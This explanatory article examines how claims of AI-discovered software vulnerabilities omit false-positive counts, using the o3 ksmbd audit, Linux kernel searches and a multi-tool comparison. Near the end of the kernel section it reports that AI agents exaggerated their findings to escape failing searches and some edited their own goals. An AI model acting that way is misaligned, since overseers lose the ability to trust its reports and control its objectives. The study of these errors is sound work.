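# Missing false-positive counts in claims of AI-discovered software vulnerabilities

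## What a vulnerability discovery claim counts and what it leaves out

AI developers, security companies and independent researchers use language models to search code for security flaws, and they tend to announce how many vulnerabilities they found in widely used programs. The count usually covers flaws that turned out to be real. Many announcements omit how many suspected flaws turned out to be wrong, how many nobody checked, and who did the checking. If one tool reports twelve suspected flaws and another reports two thousand, and ten are real in each case, both can be announced as finding ten vulnerabilities, even though the second tool leaves people far more reports to check.

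### From a suspicion to a public advisory

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to do harm. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines that harm as damage to "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", which covers leaked secrets, altered data and systems that stop working. The CVE Program is an international effort that keeps the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry is called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and has its own identifier. The program authorises organisations such as software makers, open-source projects, research groups and bug bounty companies to assign these identifiers.

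A severity rating estimates how bad a flaw is. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), reflects the possible technical impact and the likelihood of exploitation, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies. Ratings depend on who gives them. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws that its Claude AI models have found in open-source software lists up to three severities for a single finding: the model's, an outside security firm's and the maintainer's (Anthropic, 2026). A bug bounty program pays people for reporting flaws. The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, started one in 2019.

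Suppose a model reads the source code of an image-decoding library and concludes that a file with a false width would make the library write past the end of its reserved memory. This unchecked suspicion is a *candidate*. Someone on the finder's side may then do the *triage*, the human work of deciding whether the flaw is real, whether it matters for security and how severe it is. The most useful aid is a *reproducer*, in this case an image file that crashes the library when a program opens it. If the candidate passes triage, the finder sends it to the library's maintainers, and it becomes a *report*.

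The maintainers then triage the report again. *Report Validation*, a page of advice from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that "just because it was reported doesn't make it true." It also advises coordinators, who pass reports between finders and software makers, to presume that a report is credible and look for reasons to disqualify it, because wasting some work on a bad report is better than turning away a good one. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that bad reports are occasional.

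If the maintainers accept the flaw as a security problem, it is a *confirmed vulnerability*. If they find a real defect with no security consequence, it is an *ordinary bug*. If they find no flaw, perhaps because another part of the library rejects false widths before they reach the suspect line, the report was a *false positive*. For a confirmed vulnerability, the maintainers write a fix, the flaw receives a CVE identifier, and the project publishes an advisory that names the affected versions. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adds one more phase, deployment, because users aren't protected until they install the fix.

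"Found 500 vulnerabilities" in an announcement could mean 500 candidates, 500 reports or 500 confirmed vulnerabilities, depending on the stage at which they were counted.

### Precision, recall and two error rates

Four ratios describe how well a tool performs. *Precision* is the share of checked candidates that are true, and the *false discovery rate* is the share that are false. *Recall* is the share of the vulnerabilities actually present that the tool finds. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe pieces of code that the tool wrongly flags. People often confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate because both count the same mistakes, but the first divides them by all the safe code and the second by everything the tool flagged.

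The table shows one imaginary tool's results on two code bases of 1,000 functions each (a function is a small named unit of a program). The example specifies which functions are vulnerable, so every candidate can count as checked.

| | 10 vulnerable functions | 100 vulnerable functions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe functions | 990 | 900 |
| True candidates | 8 | 80 |
| False candidates | 40 | 36 |
| Recall | 8 / 10 = 80% | 80 / 100 = 80% |
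| False positive rate | 40 / 990 = 4% | 36 / 900 = 4% |
| Precision | 8 / 48 = 17% | 80 / 116 = 69% |
| False discovery rate | 40 / 48 = 83% | 36 / 116 = 31% |

If 10 of a code base's 1,000 functions are vulnerable, a seller could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 4% for a tool even though 83% of the reports maintainers receive from it are wrong. Accuracy, the share of all functions that the tool labels correctly, is an even worse guide. The tool scores 95.8%, while one that never flags anything would score 99%.

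The tool is equally good in both columns. What differs is the *base rate*, meaning how common vulnerabilities are in the code. A short formula separates the two influences:

true candidates / false candidates = (vulnerable functions / safe functions) × (recall / false positive rate)

The first factor on the right depends on the code and the second on the tool. With 10 vulnerable functions, the product is 1/99 × 19.8, or one true candidate for every five false ones. With 100, it is 1/9 × 20, or a little over two true candidates for each false one. A false discovery rate measured on one code base therefore doesn't carry over to another, even if the tool behaves identically on both.

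A benchmark can show which of two tools is better without showing how many false positives either would produce in real use. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of AI systems that check academic citations, applies the same arithmetic and finds that precision drops sharply when fake citations are rare. The ranking of the tools doesn't change, because the proportion of fake citations is the same for all of them.

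### The base-rate effect in security

The base-rate argument entered computer security through intrusion detection, which means watching a system's logs for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people that the 1% of them who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do. Ignoring the rarity of the disease when interpreting a positive result is the base-rate fallacy.

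Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would ignore the alarms.

Despite the warning, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that the base-rate fallacy still affected intrusion detection. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, surveyed the researchers who wrote 30 leading papers in the field. Of those who answered, 77% agreed that the fallacy is frequent in security papers, and only 46% thought it easy to avoid.

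Vulnerabilities in code are rare too, though less rare than intrusions in a log. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, give one vulnerability per 500 functions as a rough figure for C code by experienced developers. At that base rate the imaginary tool from the table would be wrong about 96% of the time. Their data also show how much projects differ. The image library LibPNG has 13 functions labelled safe for every vulnerable one, and the messaging program Pidgin has 297. With the same recall and the same 4%, the tool's false discovery rate would be about 40% on LibPNG and 94% on Pidgin. (This is arithmetic rather than a measurement. It assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay fixed from project to project, and real tools may not oblige.)

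Benchmarks often hide the effect because they contain about as much vulnerable code as safe code. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, May 2026) tested several models on a balanced set of 150 samples. The team had built the model that ranked first, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the figures for a rival model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, still illustrate the effect. It had a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 43%. It flagged 103 samples, and its rates imply that about 31 of those were safe, a false discovery rate of 30%. If both rates held in code with one vulnerability per 500 functions, the model would flag about 230 safe functions for each vulnerable one.

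*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) is the extreme case. Its test set contained only vulnerable functions, so a false positive was impossible and precision was 1.0, as the paper notes. In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) ran four older detectors on entire code bases instead of their original test sets, and precision fell by as much as 95 percentage points. The change in base rate can't explain the whole drop, since the study also found that the detectors relied on particular words in the code.

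### Why an open-ended search rarely has a false positive rate

Calculating a false positive rate requires knowing how many safe places the tool examined. A benchmark includes that number, but a search through a live project doesn't, and it isn't obvious what should count as a place. Forty false candidates among 990 safe functions give a rate of 4%. If each function has 30 lines and the researcher counts lines instead, the same forty mistakes give a rate of 0.13%. A model that looks for flaws arising from the interaction of several functions could have flagged any combination of them, and nobody can usefully count those combinations.

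No one knows for certain which code is safe, either. Most datasets label a function safe when nobody has reported a flaw in it. Chakraborty and colleagues prefer to call such functions "uncertain" because, in one well-known dataset, 15% of the vulnerable samples also appeared among the supposedly non-vulnerable ones. This happens when researchers label a function safe when they collect it, and a later fix reveals that it was already vulnerable.

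*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026), a benchmark from the makers of a commercial scanner, gets around the problem by using 120 hand-labelled pieces of code that look dangerous but are demonstrably safe, and counting how many a scanner wrongly flags. That is a fair test, but the resulting rate isn't comparable with one measured on ordinary code, most of which doesn't look dangerous. Elsewhere, the paper uses "false positive rate" to mean the share of a tool's findings that are wrong, which is the false discovery rate. Anthropic's dashboard also uses a standard term in a different sense. In statistics, "true positive rate" is another name for recall, but the dashboard uses it for precision, the share of findings reviewed by outside firms that those firms confirmed as real. The safest way to interpret any such percentage is to ignore its name and find out what the author divided by.

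Recall has the same problem. *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) points out that, for security data in general, nobody can estimate what share of real cases a system caught without knowing how many exist. Researchers can measure recall on known flaws. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did so with 265 of them, but for live projects it reported false discovery rates instead. An open-ended search can therefore yield precision but not recall, and strictly speaking the precision applies only to the candidates that somebody checked.

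### The denominators a claim can omit

In a hypothetical programme, a team runs a model 500 times over a collection of projects and gets 1,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Staff check 100 of them and send 40 to maintainers, who confirm 20. The team announces "20 vulnerabilities found". It could have compared that number with the 500 runs, the 1,000 candidates, the 100 checked or the 40 sent to maintainers.

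| Denominator | Number | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports sent | 40 | 50% confirmed | What maintainers receive, after staff have filtered it |
| Candidates checked | 100 | 20% confirmed | Precision among the candidates that staff looked at |
| Candidates produced | 1,000 | 2% confirmed so far | A minimum for the share that are real |
| Attempts run | 500 | 1 per 25 runs | How much searching each success took |

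A team that publishes only the 50% figure credits the model with work its staff did. The figure leaves out the 60 candidates that staff rejected and the hours they spent rejecting them. It is still the right number for a maintainer deciding whether to welcome the team's reports, but 20% is closer to what someone running the same model without the staff could expect.

The 900 unchecked candidates have not been classified as true or false positives. If staff picked their 100 at random, about 180 of the rest should be real. If they began with the most convincing ones, as people with limited time tend to do, a smaller share of the rest is probably real, but how much smaller is unknown. The number of unchecked candidates grows with the size of the search, since a large scanning programme can produce candidates faster than people can check them.

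The number of runs is the easiest denominator to forget, because failed runs leave little record. A model's answers vary between runs, so it may find a flaw in only one run out of a hundred. That flaw is still a real discovery, but someone had to check whatever the other ninety-nine produced.

Even a published total can be less reliable than it looks. On Anthropic's dashboard, "acknowledged by maintainer" means that the maintainer responded, not necessarily that they agreed with the report. In November 2026, the company lowered its total of reports sent, mainly because many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

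### What a count of CVEs establishes

Some announcements give only the number of CVEs, which leaves out all four denominators. The number is still useful because readers can normally assume that the flaws it counts were real. Under the CVE Program's rules, the organisation that assigns an identifier should have reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, and behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

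A CVE identifier is good evidence of a real flaw, but the maintainers haven't always confirmed the vulnerability. The rules favour inclusion, so an organisation that can't reach a clear decision after an honest effort should assign the identifier anyway, to give people a way to refer to the problem. It can later reject the entry if it decides that no vulnerability existed, and anyone who disagrees with an entry can dispute it. The maintainer also doesn't always make the decision. A software maker that takes part in the CVE program gets the first chance to decide, but if a flaw is already public and the maker declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to others in the program.

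A CVE count can also be too low. A flaw gets an identifier only if it is public or soon will be, so the count may not yet include recent findings. Products that share the same faulty code also share one CVE.

A count of CVEs doesn't give any kind of rate. A tool credited with twenty CVEs may have produced five false reports or five thousand. The count also doesn't show how many flaws the tool missed or, without severity ratings, how serious the twenty were. A team using the same model will probably collect more CVEs if it doubles its runs or moves on to code where flaws are more common, and it may well send maintainers more false reports too.

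## The o3 audit of Linux kernel code: one new flaw and about fifty false leads

CVE-2025-37899 is a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, that OpenAI's o3 model found in spring 2025. The catalogue entry gives no error rate, but Sean Heelan, the researcher who ran the model, published one. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how often he ran o3, how often it was wrong, and roughly how many false reports accompanied the one new discovery.

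Heelan had been examining ksmbd by hand as a break from building tools around language models. ksmbd is a file server inside the kernel that lets other computers read and write shared files over a network using the SMB protocol. When OpenAI released o3, he used the flaws he had already found as a quick test of the model.

### Two mistakes with the same user record

Both flaws described here are use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing ("freeing") it. By then the block may hold something else, so the program can crash or corrupt other data.

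When a computer connects to ksmbd, the server opens a session, which points to a record of the user who logged in. Heelan himself found the first flaw, CVE-2025-37778, in the code that logs users in through Kerberos, a common authentication system. If the session is already valid, this code frees the old user record and authenticates again. This is unsafe because authentication can fail without installing a new record, and the server can then read the freed one.

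The second flaw, which o3 found, is in the logoff code. This code waits only for requests on its own connection to finish, then frees the user record and clears the pointer to it. But SMB lets two connections share a session, so a request on the other connection may still be using the record when the code frees it.

Kernel developers fixed the logoff flaw in May 2025. *Удалённая уязвимость в модуле ksmbd ядра Linux, выявленная при помощи AI*, on the Russian news site OpenNET, lists five kernel versions with the fix, from 6.1.138 to 6.15-rc5. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-37899*, the kernel project itself assigned the CVE identifier, so this was a confirmed vulnerability in the strict sense.

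### One hundred runs of the same question

Heelan used o3 through its API, with no tools for running code or searching files. He wanted to know how the model would perform in an automatic scanner, so he selected code using a method that a scanner could follow. He began with the function that handles "session setup" requests and added every function it calls, to a call depth of three. He also included the code that reads a request, chooses a handler for it and closes the connection. He expected more false positives without this code, because o3 would have had to make assumptions about how the data was set up. The selected code totaled about 3,300 lines.

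In his prompt, Heelan told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws, explained what ksmbd does and what kinds of attack mattered, and urged the model to report nothing rather than something false. He compared the prompt to "saying a prayer" and hadn't run enough tests to know whether the last instruction helped.

This setup gave o3 a good deal of help. Heelan chose a depth of three because that was how much code the model needed to understand the Kerberos flaw, and he named the right type of flaw in the prompt. This was a reasonable test of whether o3 could recognise a flaw in code that contained one, but it couldn't show how many false alarms o3 would raise in code with nothing wrong.

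He sent the same request 100 times, then repeated the experiment with more code.

| | About 3,300 lines | About 12,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that found the Kerberos flaw | 8 | 1 |
| Runs that reported no flaw | 66 | Not given |
| False candidates | 28 | Not given |
| Previously unknown flaws | None mentioned | 1 |
| True to false | 8:28, or 1:3.5 | About 1:50 |

### What the smaller test measured

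With eight true candidates and 28 false ones, precision is 22% and the false discovery rate is 78%. (Heelan calls the candidates "reports", though he hadn't sent them to the kernel's maintainers.) His counts of 8 runs, 66 runs and 28 remaining reports add up to 102 rather than 100, perhaps because a couple of runs produced two candidates each or because he miscounted. If there were really 26 false candidates, precision would be 24%, so the discrepancy barely changes the result.

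More importantly, all eight true candidates described the same flaw, so someone who read all 36 candidates would find only one vulnerability. A reader who took them in random order, recognised the real flaw on sight and stopped there would read about three false candidates first.

Repeating the question raises both the chance of finding the flaw and the number of false candidates. If each run has an 8% chance of finding the flaw, it takes 28 runs to have a 90% chance of finding it at least once. Those runs would also produce about eight false candidates.

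Heelan gave two older models from Anthropic the same test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. He concluded that o3 was two to three times as good as Sonnet 3.7 on this benchmark. That comparison covers only successes, and he didn't report how many false candidates either Claude model produced. A model with three successes and two false alarms might be easier to work with than one with eight successes and 28 false alarms.

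The 22% also comes from code that Heelan knew was faulty. Precision depends on the base rate of flaws, so it would have been zero on another 3,300 lines that had none.

### What 1:50 could mean

For the larger test, Heelan gave o3 the handlers for all the SMB commands at once. A scanner that can take in whole files is easier to build than one that must split them first. Only one run found the Kerberos flaw. But in the other runs' output, he found a description of a similar flaw in the logoff code, which he hadn't known about.

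He put the signal-to-noise ratio at "~1:50" and gave no counts. This most naturally means fifty false candidates for every true one, a precision of about 2%. On that reading, o3 produced around 50 false candidates in its 100 runs if he counted only the new flaw as signal, or around 100 if he also counted the rediscovered Kerberos flaw. The ratio could also refer to runs, though that reading is strained. If the new flaw turned up once, two of the 100 runs succeeded, which is also one in 50. "Noise" would then include runs that reported nothing, and the precision would be unknown.

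On the natural reading, the ratio of false to true candidates rose about 14-fold when the code became 3.6 times longer, in large part because o3 missed the flaw more often. If o3 reported 50 false candidates and one true one on the longer code, the false candidates less than doubled while the true ones fell from eight to one. If it reported 100 and two, the false candidates grew in proportion to the code and the true ones fell by three quarters. Either way, o3 became much worse at finding the flaw, but not necessarily more prone to false alarms per line of code.

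The false candidates also made the true ones less useful. Heelan had proposed fixing the Kerberos flaw by clearing the pointer after freeing the record. He realised from o3's account of the logoff flaw that this wasn't enough, because the logoff code already cleared its pointer and was still unsafe. When he went back to o3's earlier output on the Kerberos flaw, he found that o3 had made the same mistake in some candidates but had identified the problem with shared sessions in others. He concluded that he would in theory have written a better fix with o3's help, but that the ratio of false to true candidates was probably too high for him to say that he would have read every report carefully enough to notice the problem.

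o3 described the flaw correctly and in detail, but most of its reports were wrong, and it took someone who already knew ksmbd to pick out the correct one. One reader commented under the post that Heelan had technically discovered the flaw himself while reviewing the model's false positives, which undersells o3's contribution. Heelan argued in his reply that false output stops mattering once it can be verified automatically.

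### How other writers retold the result

Heelan published his ratio in the same post as his discovery, so other writers could have repeated both. Willison (2025), who wrote the command-line tool Heelan used, linked to the post within days. A software developer who publishes as noperator discussed the post at length in *slice*, a write-up of a follow-up experiment. News coverage included Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* and the OpenNET article. Mualem (2025) covered the discovery for the security company Upwind in *Linux Kernel SMB 0-Day Vulnerability CVE-2025-37899 Uncovered Using ChatGPT o3*. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) preserves a summary of a few sentences from a Telegram digest.

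| Retelling | Successes on the known flaw | 28 false candidates | Ratio of about 1:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Yes | No | Yes |
| noperator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beebom | Yes | No | No |
| Mualem | No | No | No |
| OpenNET | No | No | No |
| Telegram digest in GCVE | No | No | Garbled |

Only Willison kept the ratio intact, but he also wrote that o3 found the new flaw in 1 of 100 runs, a count that Heelan's post gives for the Kerberos flaw. noperator quoted the 8, 66 and 28 but ended another quotation one sentence before the ratio. The Telegram digest turned the ratio into a success rate, with o3 finding the new flaw in "only ~1 out of 50 runs". A reader would take the other 49 runs for harmless failures, when the problem was the false reports they had produced.

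Beebom's article has a similar effect because it reports o3's 8 successes in 100 runs without indicating that any of the other 92 produced false reports. OpenNET mentions false positives only as something Heelan's prompt told the model to exclude, so readers could easily conclude that there were none.

More runs do bring "higher coverage", the lesson drawn in a July 2025 social media post collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-37899* page. With the larger piece of code, o3 found the Kerberos flaw once in 100 runs. At that rate, a 90% chance of finding it would take about 230 runs, and on the natural reading of Heelan's ratio, somebody would then have to read between 115 and 230 false candidates.

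### Later searches of ksmbd and the kernel

Heelan promised a post on how o3 performed across all the flaws he had found in ksmbd, which would have shown whether the Kerberos flaw was typical. That post hadn't appeared on his blog by August 2026. His next post, *On the coming industrialisation of exploit generation with LLMs* (2026), was instead about getting models to write working attacks for a known flaw.

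noperator returned to the Kerberos flaw a few months after Heelan's experiment, with newer models and a different way of choosing code. CodeQL, a program that searches code for patterns without a language model, first produced 1,722 possible use-after-free errors across the whole of ksmbd. Limiting the search to functions within three calls of each other left 217. A small model, GPT-5 mini, cut these to nine, and the larger GPT-5 cut them to one, the Kerberos flaw. The language models took about seven minutes and cost $3.39. In ten repeat runs they found the flaw every time, and one run also returned a second candidate that noperator hadn't reviewed. Precision was therefore at least 10 out of 11.

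That is much better than 8 true candidates out of 36, but noperator knew which flaw the search had to find and had written a CodeQL query broad enough to catch it. Precision also doesn't count the flaws a tool misses, and this tool missed the logoff flaw that o3 had found. The flaw was still present in the kernel version noperator searched, 6.15-rc3, since OpenNET's list puts the fix in 6.15-rc5. The tool probably missed it because it looked for a chain of calls connecting the code that frees the memory with the code that uses it, whereas the logoff flaw involves two requests running at the same time.

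*One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) estimated the precision of BugStone, a tool that uses a language model to look for places where kernel code breaks rules about particular functions. BugStone flagged 22,568 possible violations. The researchers checked a random sample of 400 by hand and confirmed 246, a precision of 61.5%. At that rate, roughly 13,900 of the flagged violations would be real, give or take 1,100. But a real violation wasn't necessarily a vulnerability. Only 22 of the 400 risked the use of an invalid pointer, others just slowed the program down, and any security impact depended on whether an attacker could reach the code.

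The same projection can't be made for the kernel search that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described at a security conference in 2026. According to Michael Lynch's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, a short script went through the kernel's source files one at a time, prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to find a vulnerability and suggesting the current file as the place to look. Lynch counted five flaws that Carlini had fixed or reported. Carlini also had several hundred crashes that he hadn't had time to check, and he refused to send the maintainers "potential slop".

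A Hacker News reader assumed that Carlini had sorted through hundreds of false findings to get his handful of real ones. Lynch, who posts there as mtlynch, objected that nobody knew this. Carlini had presumably rejected some candidates, but the rest were unchecked rather than false. Lynch thought it possible that 80% or more were legitimate.

ksmbd attracted other searchers too. *Getting LLMs drunk to find remote Linux kernel OOB writes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a team of AI agents that found more than 20 CVEs in a few months, two of them in ksmbd. The post's summary leads with the CVE count and gives no number of rejected candidates to go with it. The researcher does report that every leading model eventually exaggerated its findings to get out of a search that was going badly, and that some edited the goals they had been set. For that reason, the grading had to happen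 outside the agents' control.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who has worked on the kernel's security team since its creation in 2005, has given three error rates for 2026. In March he described a trial in which a model produced 60 problems with a fix for each. He told the press that about a third were wrong, but according to PC Gamer's *Linux kernel maintainer says AI has suddenly become useful for devs*, he added that these "still pointed out a relatively real problem", so the error rate seems to apply to the fixes. In August, in a message quoted in a discussion on his gregkh (2026) account, he wrote that a third or more of results were "flat out wrong or harmful", even with the best tools. In his slides for a talk that year, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, the best models are wrong a quarter of the time. These rates should not be read as a trend, since he may have been counting something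 different each time.

The same slides include an anonymous case study with 108 verified critical findings from 200 targets, produced in three days for $10,000. The slide doesn't give the number of candidates that failed verification. The ratio of findings to targets, 54%, isn't a success rate, because one target can produce several candidates or none.

In 2025 Kroah-Hartman estimated that the kernel's security team received about one report a week that an AI had made up, a remark LWN ran as its *Quote of the week* (2025). By March 2026 the team was receiving five to ten security reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Most were sound, according to comments by the kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau reported in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. The new problem was duplicate reports, because many people were running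 similar tools on the same code.

The largest of these kernel searches also has the most published data on its failures. In October 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model over the 7% of the kernel that mattered most for security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the model's agents produced 2,308 candidates, and that further agents reproduced 1,724, or 74.7%, on isolated test machines. OpenAI eventually counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities that could give an ordinary user full control of a computer. The 74.7% reproduction rate is far above o3's 2%, even allowing for the different methods. These agents could test their suspicions, whereas Heelan's o3 could only read code.

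In an early run, human reviewers found that 20 of the agents' 200 claimed successes relied on a different flaw from the one under test. OpenAI then added an independent check that each demonstration used the intended flaw.

The agents couldn't reproduce the remaining 584 candidates. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* called them all false positives, which would make the false discovery rate 25%. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reported that only 3% of the remaining findings came from incorrect analysis by the model. Taken literally, that is about 18 candidates, or less than 1% of the original 2,308. The other 566 or so are neither confirmed nor refuted, so the false discovery rate at that stage could be anywhere from about 1% to 25%.

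## False discovery rates in side-by-side tests of tools

The kernel searches described so far used different models on different code, and each finder decided what counted as a mistake, so their error rates can't show which tool is more reliable. Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running eleven tools and judging all the results in the same way.

Two of the tools, OpenAI's Codex (using GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6), are general coding agents that can search files and run commands. Five are research systems that combine a language model with a fixed procedure for analysing code. RepoAudit, for example, uses a model to trace how data moves through a program, and KNighter uses one to write new checking rules from past fixes. The other four tools, including CodeQL, rely on rules that people wrote.

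The team measured the tools' recall on 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C and C++ programs and 155 in Java programs. It measured their false discovery rates on 24 live projects or parts of projects, looking for one type of flaw in each. It chose projects that had contained that type of flaw before. The team then checked up to 300 candidates (the paper calls them "warnings") per tool and project. Of the 6,442 it checked, 5,896 (92%) were false. That 92% mostly reflects the noisiest tools, and the tools differ widely.

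### Live projects in C and C++

Nine of the live projects are written in C or C++. Five are parts of the Linux kernel, and the others are the image editor ImageMagick, the text editor Vim, the multimedia toolkit gpac and the chat program bitlbee. The tools looked for memory leaks, use-after-free errors or null pointer dereferences, in which a program tries to use a pointer that doesn't point to anything. The last column of the table comes from the test on known flaws.

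| Tool | Candidates per live project | False discovery rate | Known flaws found, of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2.44 | 9% | 66 |
| Claude Code | 6.00 | 74% | 65 |
| RepoAudit | 54.33 | 93% | 0 |
| KNighter | 5.33 | 81% | 0 |
| CodeQL | 752.67 | 86% | 15 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 38.33 | 86% | 0 |
| Semgrep | 4.44 | 100% | 0 |

The results here for RepoAudit and KNighter use the models from their original papers, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and o3-mini. Switching both tools to GPT-5.4 raised their false discovery rates to 95% and 96%, though RepoAudit then found two of the known flaws instead of none.

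Codex's 9% is two false candidates out of 22. A third would have made it 14%. The team also ran each tool that uses a language model only once, so a second run could easily have given a different figure. CodeQL's 86% is based on 729 checked candidates, but that sample underrepresents gpac, which produced 94% of CodeQL's 6,774 candidates. Because the team checked no more than 300 per project, gpac supplied only 41% of the sample. If each project counted in proportion to its candidates, CodeQL's false discovery rate would be about 77%.

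The average false discovery rates can also mislead, because a tool has no rate for a project where it reports nothing, however many flaws it misses there. All 48 of KNighter's candidates came from one part of the kernel, and it reported nothing in the other eight projects.

### Few candidates or many

Codex and CodeQL suit different users. Codex produced 22 candidates on the nine projects, 20 of them true according to the study's labels. CodeQL produced 6,774. If the checked samples are representative, about 1,550 of those are true and 5,200 are false. CodeQL would then have found far more real defects than Codex, but few maintainers have time to separate them from the false positives.

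Codex found 60% of the known flaws and CodeQL found 14%, so Codex was the more thorough tool on these flaws, not merely the more cautious one. CodeQL produced many true candidates on the live projects, but nearly all of them were null pointer problems in gpac, and it missed most other kinds of flaws.

A low false discovery rate doesn't mean a search was complete either. Codex spent an average of 15 minutes and $5.38 on each of the 24 projects, one of which, the kernel's network drivers, has 3.9 million lines of code. Codex missed 40% of the known C and C++ flaws, and nobody knows how many it missed in the live projects.

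Many of the misses occur because large projects often have their own functions for reserving and releasing memory, and a tool that can't identify these functions can't detect a missing release. When Li and colleagues supplied the functions' names, recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex, from 80% to 96% for Claude Code and from 6% to 56% for CodeQL. They give no false discovery rates for that experiment, so it is unknown whether the share of false reports also rose.

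### The Linux kernel results

The five parts of the kernel contain about 6.3 million lines. Each cell in this table gives the number of false candidates out of all those the tool produced.

| Part of the kernel | Type of flaw | Codex | Claude Code | RepoAudit | KNighter | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Memory leak | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | No candidates | No candidates | No candidates |
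| Memory management | Memory leak | 2 of 6 | 2 of 2 | No candidates | No candidates | No candidates |
| Networking | Use-after-free | 0 of 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | No candidates | No candidates |
| Network drivers | Use-after-free | 0 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 1 of 1 | 39 of 48 | 1 of 1 |
| PECI drivers | Null pointer | No candidates | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | No candidates | 3 of 3 |
| Total | | 2 of 12 | 21 of 22 | 6 of 7 | 39 of 48 | 4 of 4 |

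Claude Code's false discovery rate was 95% on the kernel and 59% on the other four C and C++ projects. The second figure is lower mainly because 11 of its 15 candidates in gpac were true. An average over all nine projects would understate the rate for a kernel maintainer and overstate it for a gpac maintainer.

Codex produced four use-after-free candidates in the networking code and network drivers, and none were false. Heelan's test of o3 had a far worse ratio of true to false positives, 1:50. Codex, the newer agent, is probably more reliable, but the two results don't measure by how much, because Codex could search the code itself and Heelan counted the wrong answers from 100 runs rather than one.

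### Live projects in Java

The 15 Java projects include the automation server Jenkins and the login system Keycloak. The tools looked for resource leaks and for ways an attacker could read forbidden files or insert commands, code or web content. Not every tool supports all of these flaw types, so the number of known flaws each could have found varies.

| Tool | Candidates per live project | False discovery rate | Known flaws found |
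|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.47 | 32% | 99 of 155 |
| Claude Code | 5.13 | 82% | 127 of 155 |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 232.42 | 98% | 43 of 105 |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 22.33 | 79% | 33 of 105 |
| INFERROI with GPT-4 | 326.33 | 96% | 31 of 50 |
| LLMDFA with GPT-4 | 2.50 | 100% | 0 of 39 |
| CodeQL | 6.67 | 77% | 22 of 155 |
| Semgrep | 27.42 | 93% | 7 of 105 |
| SpotBugs | 67.20 | 86% | 23 of 155 |

On the Java projects, seven of Codex's 22 candidates were false. That is still a small number, but the false discovery rate is more than three times as high as on the C and C++ projects. CodeQL produced a very large number of candidates for gpac, but only 100 across all 15 Java projects. A description of a tool as noisy or quiet therefore needs to specify the code and the type of flaw.

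IRIS uses a language model to select relevant functions for CodeQL to analyze. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 cut the number of candidates by 90%, but IRIS also found ten fewer of the known flaws. On live projects, the same change barely helped INFERROI, which looks only for resource leaks, and its false discovery rate stayed at 96%.

On the known Java flaws, Claude Code had higher recall than Codex, 82% to 64%. It did not keep this advantage on the 24 live projects, where 28 of its 131 candidates were true, compared with 35 of Codex's 44. One possible reason for the difference is that the known flaws are public, so some may have been in the models' training data. Another is that Codex itself classified the live-project candidates as true or false.

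### Codex as the judge of its own candidates

Two of the researchers checked 355 candidates by hand in a little over 150 hours of work, about 25 minutes each. At that pace, all 6,442 would have taken about 2,700 hours. The team therefore gave Codex each candidate, along with the project's code, to label as true or false. These included candidates from Codex itself as well as from the other tools.

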